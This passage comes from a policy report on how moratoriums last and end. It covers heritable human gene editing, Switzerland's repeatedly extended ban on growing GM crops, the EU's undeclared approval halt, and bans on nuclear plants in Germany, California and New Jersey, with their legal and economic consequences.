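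In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making gene-edited children. They included Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute, a genetics research center; the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang; and Paul Berg, who had organized the recombinant DNA pause 45 years earlier. The group proposed a fixed period and suggested that five years "might be appropriate", according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Countries could then set their own rules, with an international framework to ensure that public discussion came first. Laboratory research and somatic editing could continue, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains.

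NIH supported the call, but other leading scientists did not. Jennifer Doudna, Charpentier's co-discoverer, said that she saw a moratorium as "of indefinite length" and giving "no pathway toward possible responsible use", according to BioEdge. Her objection to the length doesn't fit the proposal, which suggested five years. She preferred "strict regulation that precludes use" until the scientific, ethical and societal issues were resolved, which amounts to a conditional moratorium and could easily last longer than five years.

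David Baltimore, George Daley and George Church made a better version of the objection. They thought nobody could enforce the moratorium, its length was unclear, and nobody clearly had the authority to end it. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter with Berg, but its signers could settle the matter at their own meeting. In 2019 the decisions belonged to governments worldwide, which had no comparable meeting planned.

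Advisory Board (2019) reported that Doudna also feared a moratorium would drive the work underground. That could happen, but He Jiankui had surprised the field when there was no formal moratorium. Church and the British researcher Helen O'Neill pointed out that many countries already had stricter rules than the proposed moratorium. Marcy Darnovsky, whose Center for Genetics and Society campaigns against germline editing, wanted a permanent ban but supported the aims of the call. She hoped a global discussion would bring people around to her view. Lander could imagine allowing some uses. The two fit Herzog and Parson's account of how a moratorium unites people who disagree about how it should end.

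The US national academies and Britain's Royal Society took a middle position. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), they shared the signers' concerns and announced an international commission to define criteria for judging proposed trials. Cohen (2019) noted in *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* that their letter to *Nature* did not mention a moratorium.

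The five years seem never to have formally started. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argued that neither a moratorium nor international law was likely to work, and that building agreement among people in the field would do more. Some writers later treated the moratorium as if it were in force. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* (2024), for example, discusses a five-year international moratorium that was "about to expire". When the five years had passed, national laws and the American rider were still in place, so the date made no practical difference.

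### The ten-year call and the new companies

On 27 May 2025, three organizations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing for a further ten years. They were the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). In a joint statement summarized by ISCT (2025), they said that there was too little evidence of safety, that the technique would be useful in few cases while other treatments were improving, and that there was no global agreement on the ethics.

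BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* reports that the statement has no legal force and aims to guide legislatures. Many members of these organizations develop somatic therapies, so they have a commercial reason to avoid another scandal, though this doesn't make their three reasons wrong. The suggested period was twice as long as the one suggested in 2019. Switzerland has likewise extended its halt on growing genetically modified crops several times.

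The organizations repeated the call in November 2025, after reports that startups wanted to edit embryos for use in pregnancies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Origin tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations. Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to drop the rider, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

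Gene editing has improved with base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both DNA strands, the step that makes CRISPR-Cas9 risky. In mid-2026, teams led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia University reported that base editing caused fewer chromosome errors in human embryos. Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, had thought six years earlier that editing embryos was "a non-starter" but now considers it possible in the future (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). However, in some embryos the edit reached only some of the cells, a problem called mosaicism, and both teams found changes in genes they had not meant to alter. Egli says clinical use is still a long way off.

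Critics doubt the companies' motives as well as their timing. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, believes their real business is "baby improvement". Tie denies this and says Origin wants only to prevent disease. Alta Charo, a lawyer and bioethicist, worries that clinics will open in countries with looser rules, which an American law cannot prevent.

### Why the halts have lasted

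Weak demand is probably the most important reason these moratoriums have lasted. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually create several embryos by in vitro fertilization, test them, and transfer one that has not inherited it. Only a small group of patients cannot rely on this. In 1975, by contrast, many biologists wanted to return to gene splicing, and they made sure the pause ended.

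A small group of prospective parents may have a strong claim to embryo editing. NPR describes a New York woman who lost most of her large intestine at 13 because of an inherited condition. After several rounds of fertilization and testing, she and her husband had one healthy embryo, but she miscarried. They have since donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in it. Embryo editing may be harder to hold back than reproductive cloning if the technique keeps improving, because cloning never had many patients or investors behind it.

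Moral objections also prolong the halts, because people who think cloning or editing children is wrong will vote to extend a ban regardless of the safety data. Darnovsky calls germline editing unsafe, unnecessary and socially dangerous. A perfect editing tool would remove only the first objection. Some people fear later uses, such as choosing children's intelligence, and a trial limited to one fatal disease could not resolve those fears.

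There is no agreed test for lifting the halts, and the proposed tests are hard to pass. The 2015 summit's requirement of a consensus gives determined opponents something close to a veto. A safety requirement is more definite, but laboratory work can satisfy only part of it. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, points out that a trial of a pregnancy requires an actual pregnancy and a child. Church has said that proving safety would take decades, while the first edited children grew up. If legislators demand that proof before allowing a trial, the halt will never end, because only the forbidden trial could provide it. To end it, they would have to accept a lower standard, based on animals and laboratory embryos, but the rider bars the agency best placed to judge such evidence from reviewing an application that relies on it.

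## Switzerland's repeatedly extended ban on growing genetically modified crops

Swiss voters adopted a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified (GM) crops in 2005. After five extensions of three to five years each, it now runs until the end of 2030. The US Congress, by contrast, renews its halt on gene-edited babies every year. The Swiss government also commissioned a research program on the risks of GM plants, and parliament extended the moratorium even though the results were reassuring.

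### The vote of 2005

Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on a change to the constitution. On 27 November 2005, 55% of voters approved an initiative "for food from GM-free agriculture" (Buhl, *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*). The government, parliament and the large business associations had opposed it (Marjanović, 2026, *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*). The new clause barred the import and sale of GM seeds and plants for farming, gardening or forestry, and of GM animals for food production.

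Switzerland already had a strict law on genetic engineering. The University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* describes the law's step-by-step principle, under which a GM organism has to pass through closed laboratories and then field trials before anyone can sell it. The moratorium blocked only the last step. Scientists could still work with GM plants in laboratories and greenhouses and, with a permit, in open fields. Companies could still sell GM medicines and import approved GM food and animal feed, but the two big supermarket chains, Coop and Migros, chose not to stock GM food. Swiss farmers also chose not to use GM feed.

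The moratorium had two purposes from the start. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, described the first in its *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021). The initiative's sponsors mainly wanted farmers to be able to market their produce as GM-free, and wanted the law to respect the public's dislike of GM food. The second purpose was to gain time for research and for rules to protect conventional farms, which is why research stayed legal. New evidence could serve the second purpose but had little bearing on the first.

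### Five extensions

| Parliament's decision | New end date | Added time | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 27 November 2013 | 3 years | Let the research program finish |
| March 2013 | 27 November 2017 | 4 years | Public opposition, and the value of a GM-free label for Swiss farming |
| June 2017 | 31 December 2021 | 4 years | The same two reasons |
| March 2022 | 31 December 2025 | 4 years | Clarify how the law should treat gene editing |
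| June 2025 | 31 December 2030 | 5 years | Finish a law on gene-edited plants |

The original moratorium was part of the constitution, which only a popular vote can amend. Parliament put the first extension into an ordinary law, so it could extend the moratorium again without a popular vote unless opponents gathered enough signatures for a referendum. The new law also stopped officials from issuing permits, instead of directly banning the growing and selling of GM crops as the original clause had.

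The extensions have been popular. In a public consultation before the fourth extension, 80% of the 116 organizations and authorities that took a position supported it and 11% opposed it. All 25 cantons (Switzerland's states) that replied were in favor, as were most farming groups, retailers and consumer associations. The lower house, the National Council, voted for it in September 2021 by 144 to 27, with 19 abstentions, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*.

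The fifth extension also passed easily, although more members of the National Council opposed it. The chamber approved it in March 2025 by 153 votes to 42, as blue News reported in *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. In June nobody in the upper house, the Council of States, voted against it.

The moratorium seems to have lapsed for a while, with no visible effect, before Parliament extended it for the fourth time. The final text of that extension, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über die Gentechnik im Ausserhumanbereich* (2022), is dated 18 March 2022, eleven weeks after the previous end date. In mid-2021 no company had an application pending to sell GM seed in Switzerland, and nobody could have obtained a permit in a few weeks.

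The end date also helps keep the moratorium lawful. The Swiss constitution protects economic freedom, so restrictions on it must be proportionate. The Bundesrat argued in 2021 that the moratorium met this test because it was temporary and covered little beyond farming, and contrasted it with a general ban. If the Bundesrat is right, supporters of a permanent ban have a legal reason to keep asking for temporary ones.

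### The research program and why its result changed so little

In December 2005, within weeks of the vote, the government launched National Research Program 59 on the benefits and risks of releasing GM plants. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, ran it from 2007 to 2011. The final report was due in mid-2012, a year and a half after the moratorium's original end date. The government asked parliament to extend the moratorium by three years so that the researchers could finish "without political pressure" (Federal Council, *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*). It also wanted the scientific and legal groundwork to be ready before the new end date (Federal Council, *GMO-free agriculture*).

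This was a sensible way to use a moratorium. The government had said what evidence was missing, paid for the research and moved the moratorium's end date to fit it. The program found no environmental risks specific to genetic engineering in agriculture, as the Bundesrat later acknowledged. Parliament still extended the moratorium by four years in March 2013.

Parliament justified that extension by citing public opposition to GM crops and the marketing value of GM-free farming, and the research had refuted neither. Farmers who earn more by selling GM-free produce have the same reason to support the moratorium whether or not GM crops are safe. During the consultation before the fourth extension, Swiss universities and the science academies declined to take a position on the moratorium, noting that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

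The scientific bodies that took a side on the fourth extension were split. The federal biosafety committee and Agroscope, the government's agricultural research center, opposed it. The federal ethics committee on biotechnology and a research institute for organic farming supported it.

The other unfinished task was to write coexistence rules to keep GM and conventional crops apart in the field and afterwards. Swiss law requires this separation so that consumers keep a choice. The 2013 extension ordered the government to write the rules before the moratorium ended, which could have allowed the ban to lapse. In 2016 the government proposed to confine GM crops to special growing zones. It planned to develop the legal framework if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest, according to *Legal bases and requirements*, a page from the federal environment office (BAFU).

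In 2017, parliament clearly rejected the zones, deleted the order to write coexistence rules, and extended the moratorium for another four years. The moratorium still had an end date, but parliament had dropped the work meant to make ending it possible.

### Whether gene editing counts

By the time of the fourth extension, the argument was mostly about gene editing. Older GM methods insert foreign DNA, such as a bacterial gene in maize, at a random place in the plant's DNA. The inserted gene and its position are unique, so tests can identify the plant with 99.9% reliability. Tools such as CRISPR can instead make a small change at a chosen place without leaving foreign DNA in the plant. The same change could arise naturally, or from treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, a decades-old breeding method that Swiss law exempts from its GM rules.

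Supporters of an exemption therefore argued that the law should not treat two nearly identical plants differently because of how breeders had made them. Opponents replied that gene editing can make several changes at once, can have unintended effects, and lacks the long record of safe use that justified exempting the older method. The European Union's highest court had made a similar argument in 2018 when it ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the EU's GM rules.

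The National Council rejected exemptions for gene editing in September 2021. In December the Council of States split 21 to 21 on an exemption, and its president used his casting vote to pass it, according to *Neue Verfahren in der Gentechnik*, a statement from economiesuisse, the main Swiss business lobby. The two houses compromised by leaving gene-edited plants under the moratorium until the end of 2025 and telling the government to propose approval rules for some of them by mid-2024. An exempted plant would have to offer added value over conventional varieties, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament paves way for genome editing*.

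A government report in February 2023 concluded, after two independent legal opinions, that all the new techniques legally count as genetic engineering and all the resulting organisms as GM organisms.

Writing the new law took longer than parliament had allowed. The government first postponed its bill to mid-2025 because it wanted to study a European Commission proposal and avoid trade barriers with the EU. It then decided to write a separate law, which moved the planned date to early 2026. The National Council's science committee described these delays in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024) and proposed extending the moratorium by two years, to the end of 2027. The government asked for five years, and both houses agreed, according to Swissinfo.

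The Bundesrat's consultation draft would make it easier for growers to get permission if authorities had already judged the environmental risks of comparable plants acceptable. Opponents of genetic engineering tried to put stricter rules in the constitution through another popular initiative. It failed in June 2026 with about 96,200 valid signatures, fewer than 4,000 short of the number required, according to SRF's *Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative*. The organizers dispute the count and have filed a criminal complaint over signatures they say went missing.

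That same month the European Parliament gave final approval to looser rules, which should apply from mid-2028, according to Kurier's *Gentechnik-Regeln*. Plants with small edits will no longer count as GM, and only their seed will need a label. This will make the Swiss moratorium harder to enforce, because Switzerland gets much of its seed from the EU and inspectors can rarely detect such edits by testing. They will probably have to rely on the EU's seed labels. Within Switzerland, the retailers Coop and Migros have joined an association that wants the country to admit CRISPR plants, according to Buhl.

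### What the moratorium has cost

The government says the moratorium has had no noticeable effect on the Swiss economy. It attributes this partly to a lack of interest across Europe in growing GM crops, which suggests that Swiss farmers would have planted few of them anyway. Farming organizations told the government that the GM-free reputation had helped them at home and abroad. International seed companies lost little, because Switzerland is a small market.

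Research seems to have suffered less than the government had feared. In 2004 it warned that companies might invest less, scientists might leave and the country's scientific reputation might decline. By 2009 it had concluded that research on genetic engineering had, if anything, grown since the moratorium began. Agroscope has run a protected site for field trials in Zurich since 2014, and by mid-2021 officials had approved eight trials there, on wheat, barley, potatoes, apples and maize.

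The government made these judgments while asking for each extension, and there seems to be no independent estimate of the cost in francs. The lack of applications to sell GM seed is also weak evidence that nobody wanted to sell it. A company may apply during the moratorium but cannot get a permit, so it has little reason to apply.

The costs could rise if gene editing produces crops that farmers want, such as varieties that need less water or fungicide. Economiesuisse, a business lobby, complained in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025) that the five-year extension would block such innovation. The government accepted in 2021 that demand might change with the climate. By then nobody had applied to run a Swiss field trial of a gene-edited plant, although such trials were legal. Perhaps there was little worth testing, or breeders saw no point in developing plants they could not sell.

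### The European Union's undeclared halt

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in late 1998 without passing a law to stop them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. When governments disagreed about an application, approval needed a large majority of their votes, so the five had enough votes to block it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve applications when governments were deadlocked, but it let them stall. Since nobody had formally adopted a moratorium, the EU could later deny that one existed.

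The five governments had in effect set a condition for ending the halt, and the EU met it by tightening its approval law in 2001 and adopting rules on labeling and tracing in 2003. Those rules took effect in April 2004, and in May the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweet corn after ministers had again failed to agree. Approvals resumed without a consensus among governments because the Commission was again willing to use its power to grant them.

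The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Its panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had broken trade law in two ways, both involving undue delay in handling applications. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. Approvals had already resumed in 2004, so the ruling did not end the halt, but the pending case probably put pressure on the Commission.

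The United States and Canada have also called the Swiss moratorium protectionist and contrary to WTO rules. The Swiss government replies that nobody can say conclusively whether the moratorium breaks those rules. The 2006 ruling may not apply to Switzerland, because the EU had stopped approving GM products in general, while Switzerland restricts only planting GM crops and raising GM animals.

European farmers still grow few GM crops. Since 2015 each EU country has been able to restrict the growing of an approved crop on its territory, for reasons including farm policy, land use and the environment. The EU thus let approvals restart while allowing reluctant governments to keep the crops out of their countries.

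The European halt had no end date and lasted about five and a half years, while the Swiss one had an end date from the beginning and will have lasted at least 25 years by the end of 2030. Two cases cannot show that end dates make halts longer, but they do show that a date forces a decision without determining the outcome. The Swiss dates made parliament return to the subject every few years, and in 2022 this led it to order a law on gene editing. But members could always postpone the deadline, which was much easier than agreeing on rules for growing GM crops. In 2025 they postponed it by five years, before the government had sent them the law that the extra time was for.

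## Bans on new nuclear power plants in Germany, California and elsewhere

Germany's nuclear moratorium of March 2011 was meant to last three months, but none of the reactors it shut down ever restarted, and the country closed its last nuclear plants in April 2023. Since 1976, California has barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of nuclear waste, which it still has not done. Nuclear power might have declined in both places without these temporary measures, because a 2002 German law already provided for closing every plant, and American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s even in states without a ban.

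### Germany's exit law and its reversal

In 2000 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy, and parliament made the agreement law in April 2002. The law banned new plants and set a limit on how much more electricity each existing plant could produce. According to *After Fukushima*, a history from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, these allowances corresponded to an average lifetime of 32 years. Companies could transfer allowances between plants, so nobody knew exactly when the last one would close. Two small plants shut, one in 2003 and the other in 2005.

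Angela Merkel's center-right coalition changed course after the 2009 election. In December 2010, parliament raised the allowances enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average. The government called nuclear power a "bridging technology" that the country needed until renewable energy could replace it, but kept the ban on new plants.

Three months later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in Japan. Merkel announced the moratorium on 14 March, saying that "we cannot go on as if nothing had happened", as Global Issues' *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (2011) reported. The government suspended the 2010 extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth reactor was already out of service. Global Issues' *Fukushima Forces Europe To Rethink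 Nuclear Energy* (2011) reported that the two oldest reactors were to close for good, so part of the halt may have been permanent from the start.

The review found that German plants were highly robust against floods, earthquakes and failures of their safety systems, but recommended better preparation for emergencies. An ethics commission concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament then cancelled the extension, restored the 2002 allowances and, for the first time, set a closing date for each plant, the last at the end of 2022. The eight idle reactors lost their permission to operate when the law took effect on 6 August. The three-month moratorium had ended about seven weeks earlier, but no company had restarted a reactor in between.

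The German government postponed the final shutdown once. In October 2022, after Russia had cut gas supplies, it decided to keep the last three reactors running until mid-April 2023, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany* (2024).

### Whether the pause caused the phase-out

Barnett used Germany as a warning that a government might extend a temporary AI pause into a long one, but the German dates don't fit this very well. The last three reactors started up in 1988 and 1989. The schedule Germany adopted in 2002 allowed an average lifetime of 32 years, which would have taken them to about 2021. Under the 2010 law they might have run until about 2033. The 2011 law set their closure for the end of 2022, which roughly restored the 2002 schedule.

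The Thirteenth Amendment was stricter than the 2002 law in one respect, because it set fixed shutdown dates, while the 2002 law let companies take as long as they needed to use up their allowances. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the fixed dates left two of the companies unable to use substantial parts of their 2002 allowances, according to its summary of the ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

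The Fukushima accident probably mattered much more than the moratorium. Germany already had a large antinuclear movement, and the Greens won control of a conservative state, Baden-Württemberg, less than two weeks after Merkel's announcement. The safety review is very unlikely to have been decisive, because its results were mostly reassuring, like those of the Swiss research program on GM plants. The constitutional court accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but held that parliament could still respond to a change in how much risk the public would tolerate.

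The moratorium may have made the decision easier. Eight reactors had been off for months without serious power shortages, so closing them permanently would not take away any electricity that people were then using. But Germany is weak evidence that a pause can lead to an unplanned ban, because most of the ban was already in place before the moratorium.

### Lawsuits and compensation

Courts later found the moratorium unlawful. RWE, which owned the two Biblis reactors in the state of Hesse, sued over the shutdown order, and a state court ruled in its favor in 2013. Germany's highest administrative court upheld the decision because the authorities had not consulted RWE first, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. RWE then claimed €235 million in damages.

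Other companies had gone along with the order. EnBW sought €261 million in compensation, but a court rejected its claim. The company had questioned the moratorium's legality in April 2011 but said in the same statement that it would not go to court, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*.

The lawsuits over the permanent closures involved far more money. The industry put its losses at about €19 billion, according to WISE International, an antinuclear group. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out and ruled that the companies had no right to compensation for the 12 extra years, because parliament had granted those years as a matter of energy policy and the companies had given up nothing for them. The companies had also had only a few months to adjust to the extension.

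The court did find that the government owed companies a remedy for two kinds of loss. The first was allowances from 2002 that companies could not use. These had been part of a bargain, compensating the companies for losing the right to run their plants indefinitely. The second was investments that companies had made in their plants between 8 December 2010, when parliament passed the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. The court thought the government had encouraged these investments and could not simply leave the owners with the loss.

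Parliament passed a law in 2018 offering up to €1 billion in compensation, but the court found it inadequate in 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. In 2021 the government settled all the disputes for about €2.4 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* gives the shares as €1.425 billion for the Swedish company Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. Vattenfall alone had sought almost €4.7 billion from an arbitration tribunal in Washington, according to Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes for 2.9b*. Friends of the Earth Germany still thought the government had paid far too much.

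The companies recovered about an eighth of what the industry said it had lost. They would probably have received more if the 2010 extension had been in force for years and they had made new investments that depended on it.

### What the closures cost the public

Compensation is a small part of the cost in the best-known estimate. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on German power plants to estimate how each would have run without the closures after Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from some 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but still attributed most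 of the cost to deaths.

Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that Germany and Japan together could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut coal power instead of nuclear power. This figure is not comparable with the other one, because it covers two countries and assumes that both governments would have deliberately burned less coal.

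Renewable energy grew faster than nuclear power shrank, so Germany did not burn more coal overall. Defenders of the phase-out point this out, but it doesn't rebut the estimates, because Germany could have burned even less coal if it had built the same wind and solar farms and kept its reactors. A better reply is that the phase-out made the expansion of renewables politically possible, in which case keeping the reactors would have meant building fewer wind farms. It is hard to say how much of the expansion depended on the phase-out.

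Another objection is that closing a reactor removes a small risk of a very large accident and stops the production of more waste. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that the accident risk would have to be much greater than most estimates to justify the closures. People who distrust those estimates will not find this convincing, but the number of deaths from coal is also an estimate, based on well-established links between air pollution and disease.

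A more serious problem with blaming the moratorium is that the estimates compare the closures with a world in which the reactors kept running. Under the 2002 law, some would have closed soon anyway. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) records that by October 2015 four of the closed reactors, including both at Biblis, had no allowance left from 2002. Much of the harm in the later years is therefore due to the 2002 policy, and the moratorium and the 2011 law can be blamed mainly for bringing it forward.

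### Why Germany has not gone back

Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a conservative, regrets the phase-out but called it "irreversible" in March 2026, according to El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear es* (2026). One reason, according to ERR's *Merz*, is that a repeal would need a majority in parliament and his Social Democratic partners oppose it. He could get the votes only from the far-right AfD, with which he refuses to work.

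The companies are not asking for a repeal either. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, has said a private company cannot invest in small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, because no supplier will guarantee the price and the completion date.

In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the German government that restarting old plants was still "technically feasible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). But the owners are dismantling the reactors, so a restart becomes more expensive every year. Lifting the ban would not bring back a demolished plant, whereas a laboratory can usually resume an experiment after a pause.

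### California's waste condition

California's 1976 law is a moratorium that continues by default until a condition is met. The state's energy commission may not approve a new nuclear plant until it finds that the United States "has approved and there exists a demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste, in the words of LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, and it must report its findings to the Legislature. The law exempts the Diablo Canyon and San Onofre plants, which were already under way. A companion rule, quoted in LegalFix's *Section 25524.1* (2019), sets a similar condition for plants that would need to reprocess their used fuel.

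Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility challenged California's ban in court, arguing that Congress had made the federal government responsible for nuclear power. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in 1983. It held that only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants, but states may decide whether they need a plant and whether it makes economic sense. California had said that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down or cost far more than expected. The justices accepted this as an economic reason and declined to look for hidden motives.

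If legislators had said they were protecting people from radiation, the court would have struck down the ban. Many supporters surely worried about radiation, so the ban survived partly because of how its drafters explained it.

The condition depends on people outside California who have no obligation to meet it. In 1982 Congress passed a law under which the federal government was to start taking waste from power companies in 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site, but Nevada fought the project, and the Obama administration abandoned it. Power companies still keep the waste at more than 70 sites, first in pools of water and later in steel or concrete casks, according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities*. Haakon Williams, who heads an antinuclear group, is quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate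 Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) as saying that the country is "hardly any closer" to a solution than it was in 1976.

A company that wants to build a reactor in California can do very little to meet this condition. It can make its design safer or cheaper, but it cannot persuade Nevada to accept the waste. Nevada's refusal keeps the condition from being met, so opponents of nuclear power in California do not have to obstruct it themselves.

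California's law requires an approved and demonstrated means of disposing of nuclear waste, but it does not mention an operating disposal site. A commission that favors nuclear power might therefore find the condition satisfied earlier than most people assume. The Legislature can also repeal the law at any time, so the moratorium has lasted fifty years both because the federal government has failed to approve a means of disposal and because no majority of legislators has wanted to end it.

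### The claim that US regulation amounted to a ban

Most US states have had no ban on new reactors, yet American utilities built almost none for decades. Barnett and others blame a regulatory ratchet, in which officials add rules after each accident or new worry and rarely remove them, until construction becomes too expensive. If they are right, regulation produced a de facto ban without a vote.

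The construction record partly supports the claim. U.S. utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the late 2000s, and they canceled more than 100 earlier orders. The only two reactors they have started and finished since then are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. These opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and opponents quoted by Davis Vanguard put the cost at $32 billion.

But the orders stopped too early for the ratchet to be the whole explanation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, began work in 1975, after orders had collapsed. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to many of the new rules, happened in March 1979, after the last order. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and then much more slowly. Utilities canceled many coal plants too. High interest rates also hurt nuclear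 projects, which take years to build before they earn anything.

Regulators also kept licensing plants. The US fleet grew to 112 reactors by 1990 as utilities finished projects begun years earlier. In the 2010s the NRC issued licenses for 14 new reactors, but companies completed only the two at Vogtle. They abandoned two more in South Carolina after construction had begun and never started the rest. These companies had licenses, so they were not facing a ban in the ordinary sense. They stopped mainly because natural gas had become cheap while reactors were still expensive. Weak demand and low power prices even closed existing reactors (Tomich 2026, *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*).

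Regulation could still be the reason reactors cost so much, but its effects are hard to separate from those of poor management. Using five decades of cost data, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as the supervision of workers, rather than to equipment. They found that safety rules accounted for only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. However, when a regulator changes a rule halfway through construction, builders have to redo work while crews sit idle, and some of the resulting cost looks like poor management.

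France has a different regulator from the United States and a large nuclear industry, but its newest reactor, at Flamanville, was finished about twelve years late and cost roughly four times its original budget. South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly and brought its costs down. This suggests that building reactors regularly does a great deal to lower their cost. If so, the long gap in American construction made later reactors more expensive, whatever caused the gap.

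Regulation probably made a bad market for reactors worse and prolonged the slump, but it was not a de facto ban. Some rules still seem to slow projects for little benefit. In September 2026, a House committee unanimously advanced six bills to reform mandatory hearings, NRC staffing and other matters (Finan 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*). The same month, the NRC issued its first construction permit for a small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee (Rowe 2026, *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*).

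### Repeals in American states

New Jersey had a rule much like California's. The state could not issue a permit for a nuclear plant until the federal government had established a permanent site for the waste. In April 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law that removed this condition, which she called "an outdated standard that cannot be met". New plants must now meet NRC rules for storing their waste, as existing plants already do.

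Nothing about nuclear waste had changed, but energy prices in the state had risen nearly 78% since 2016, according to Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*. Sherrill had declared a state of emergency over utility costs on her first day in office. In July she signed a second law to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, about the output of one large reactor (World Nuclear News, *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear*, 2026).

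Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia had repealed their own restrictions between 2016 and 2022, also without a federal waste site in place. Illinois lifted its ban on small reactors first and on large ones later. Tomich attributes the recent enthusiasm among Democratic governors largely to the sharp rise in electricity demand from data centers and to the slowdown in federal money for renewables. Barry Rabe, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, adds that the Trump administration is spending billions of dollars on nuclear power. Support for nuclear energy among Democrats also rose in Gallup's polls, from 34% in 2016 to 46% in 2025.

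California has moved more slowly. One bill to amend the ban failed in January 2026 without a committee hearing, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025). Another, by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, would have exempted any reactor whose design the NRC had licensed. Environmental groups opposed it, citing the cost of new reactors, the waste still stored at closed plants and the Trump administration's loosening of federal safety rules. Days before its first hearing, the bill was reduced to ordering a study. The Legislature passed it in August, and Newsroom America lists it among the bills that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed by 30 September.

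The arguments in California are now mostly about price and climate. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) describes lawmakers who appear much less worried about waste than about the state's goal of using only clean electricity by 2045. Opponents reply that renewable sources already supply 70% of the electricity California generates, and that new reactors would raise bills that are nearly double the national average. The state has been more willing to keep existing reactors running, and it postponed the closure of Diablo Canyon from 2025 to 2030 and may postpone it again.

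### Repeals in Europe

European governments changed their minds mostly after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce and expensive. Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Three months later the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban on new plants that voters had approved in 2017.

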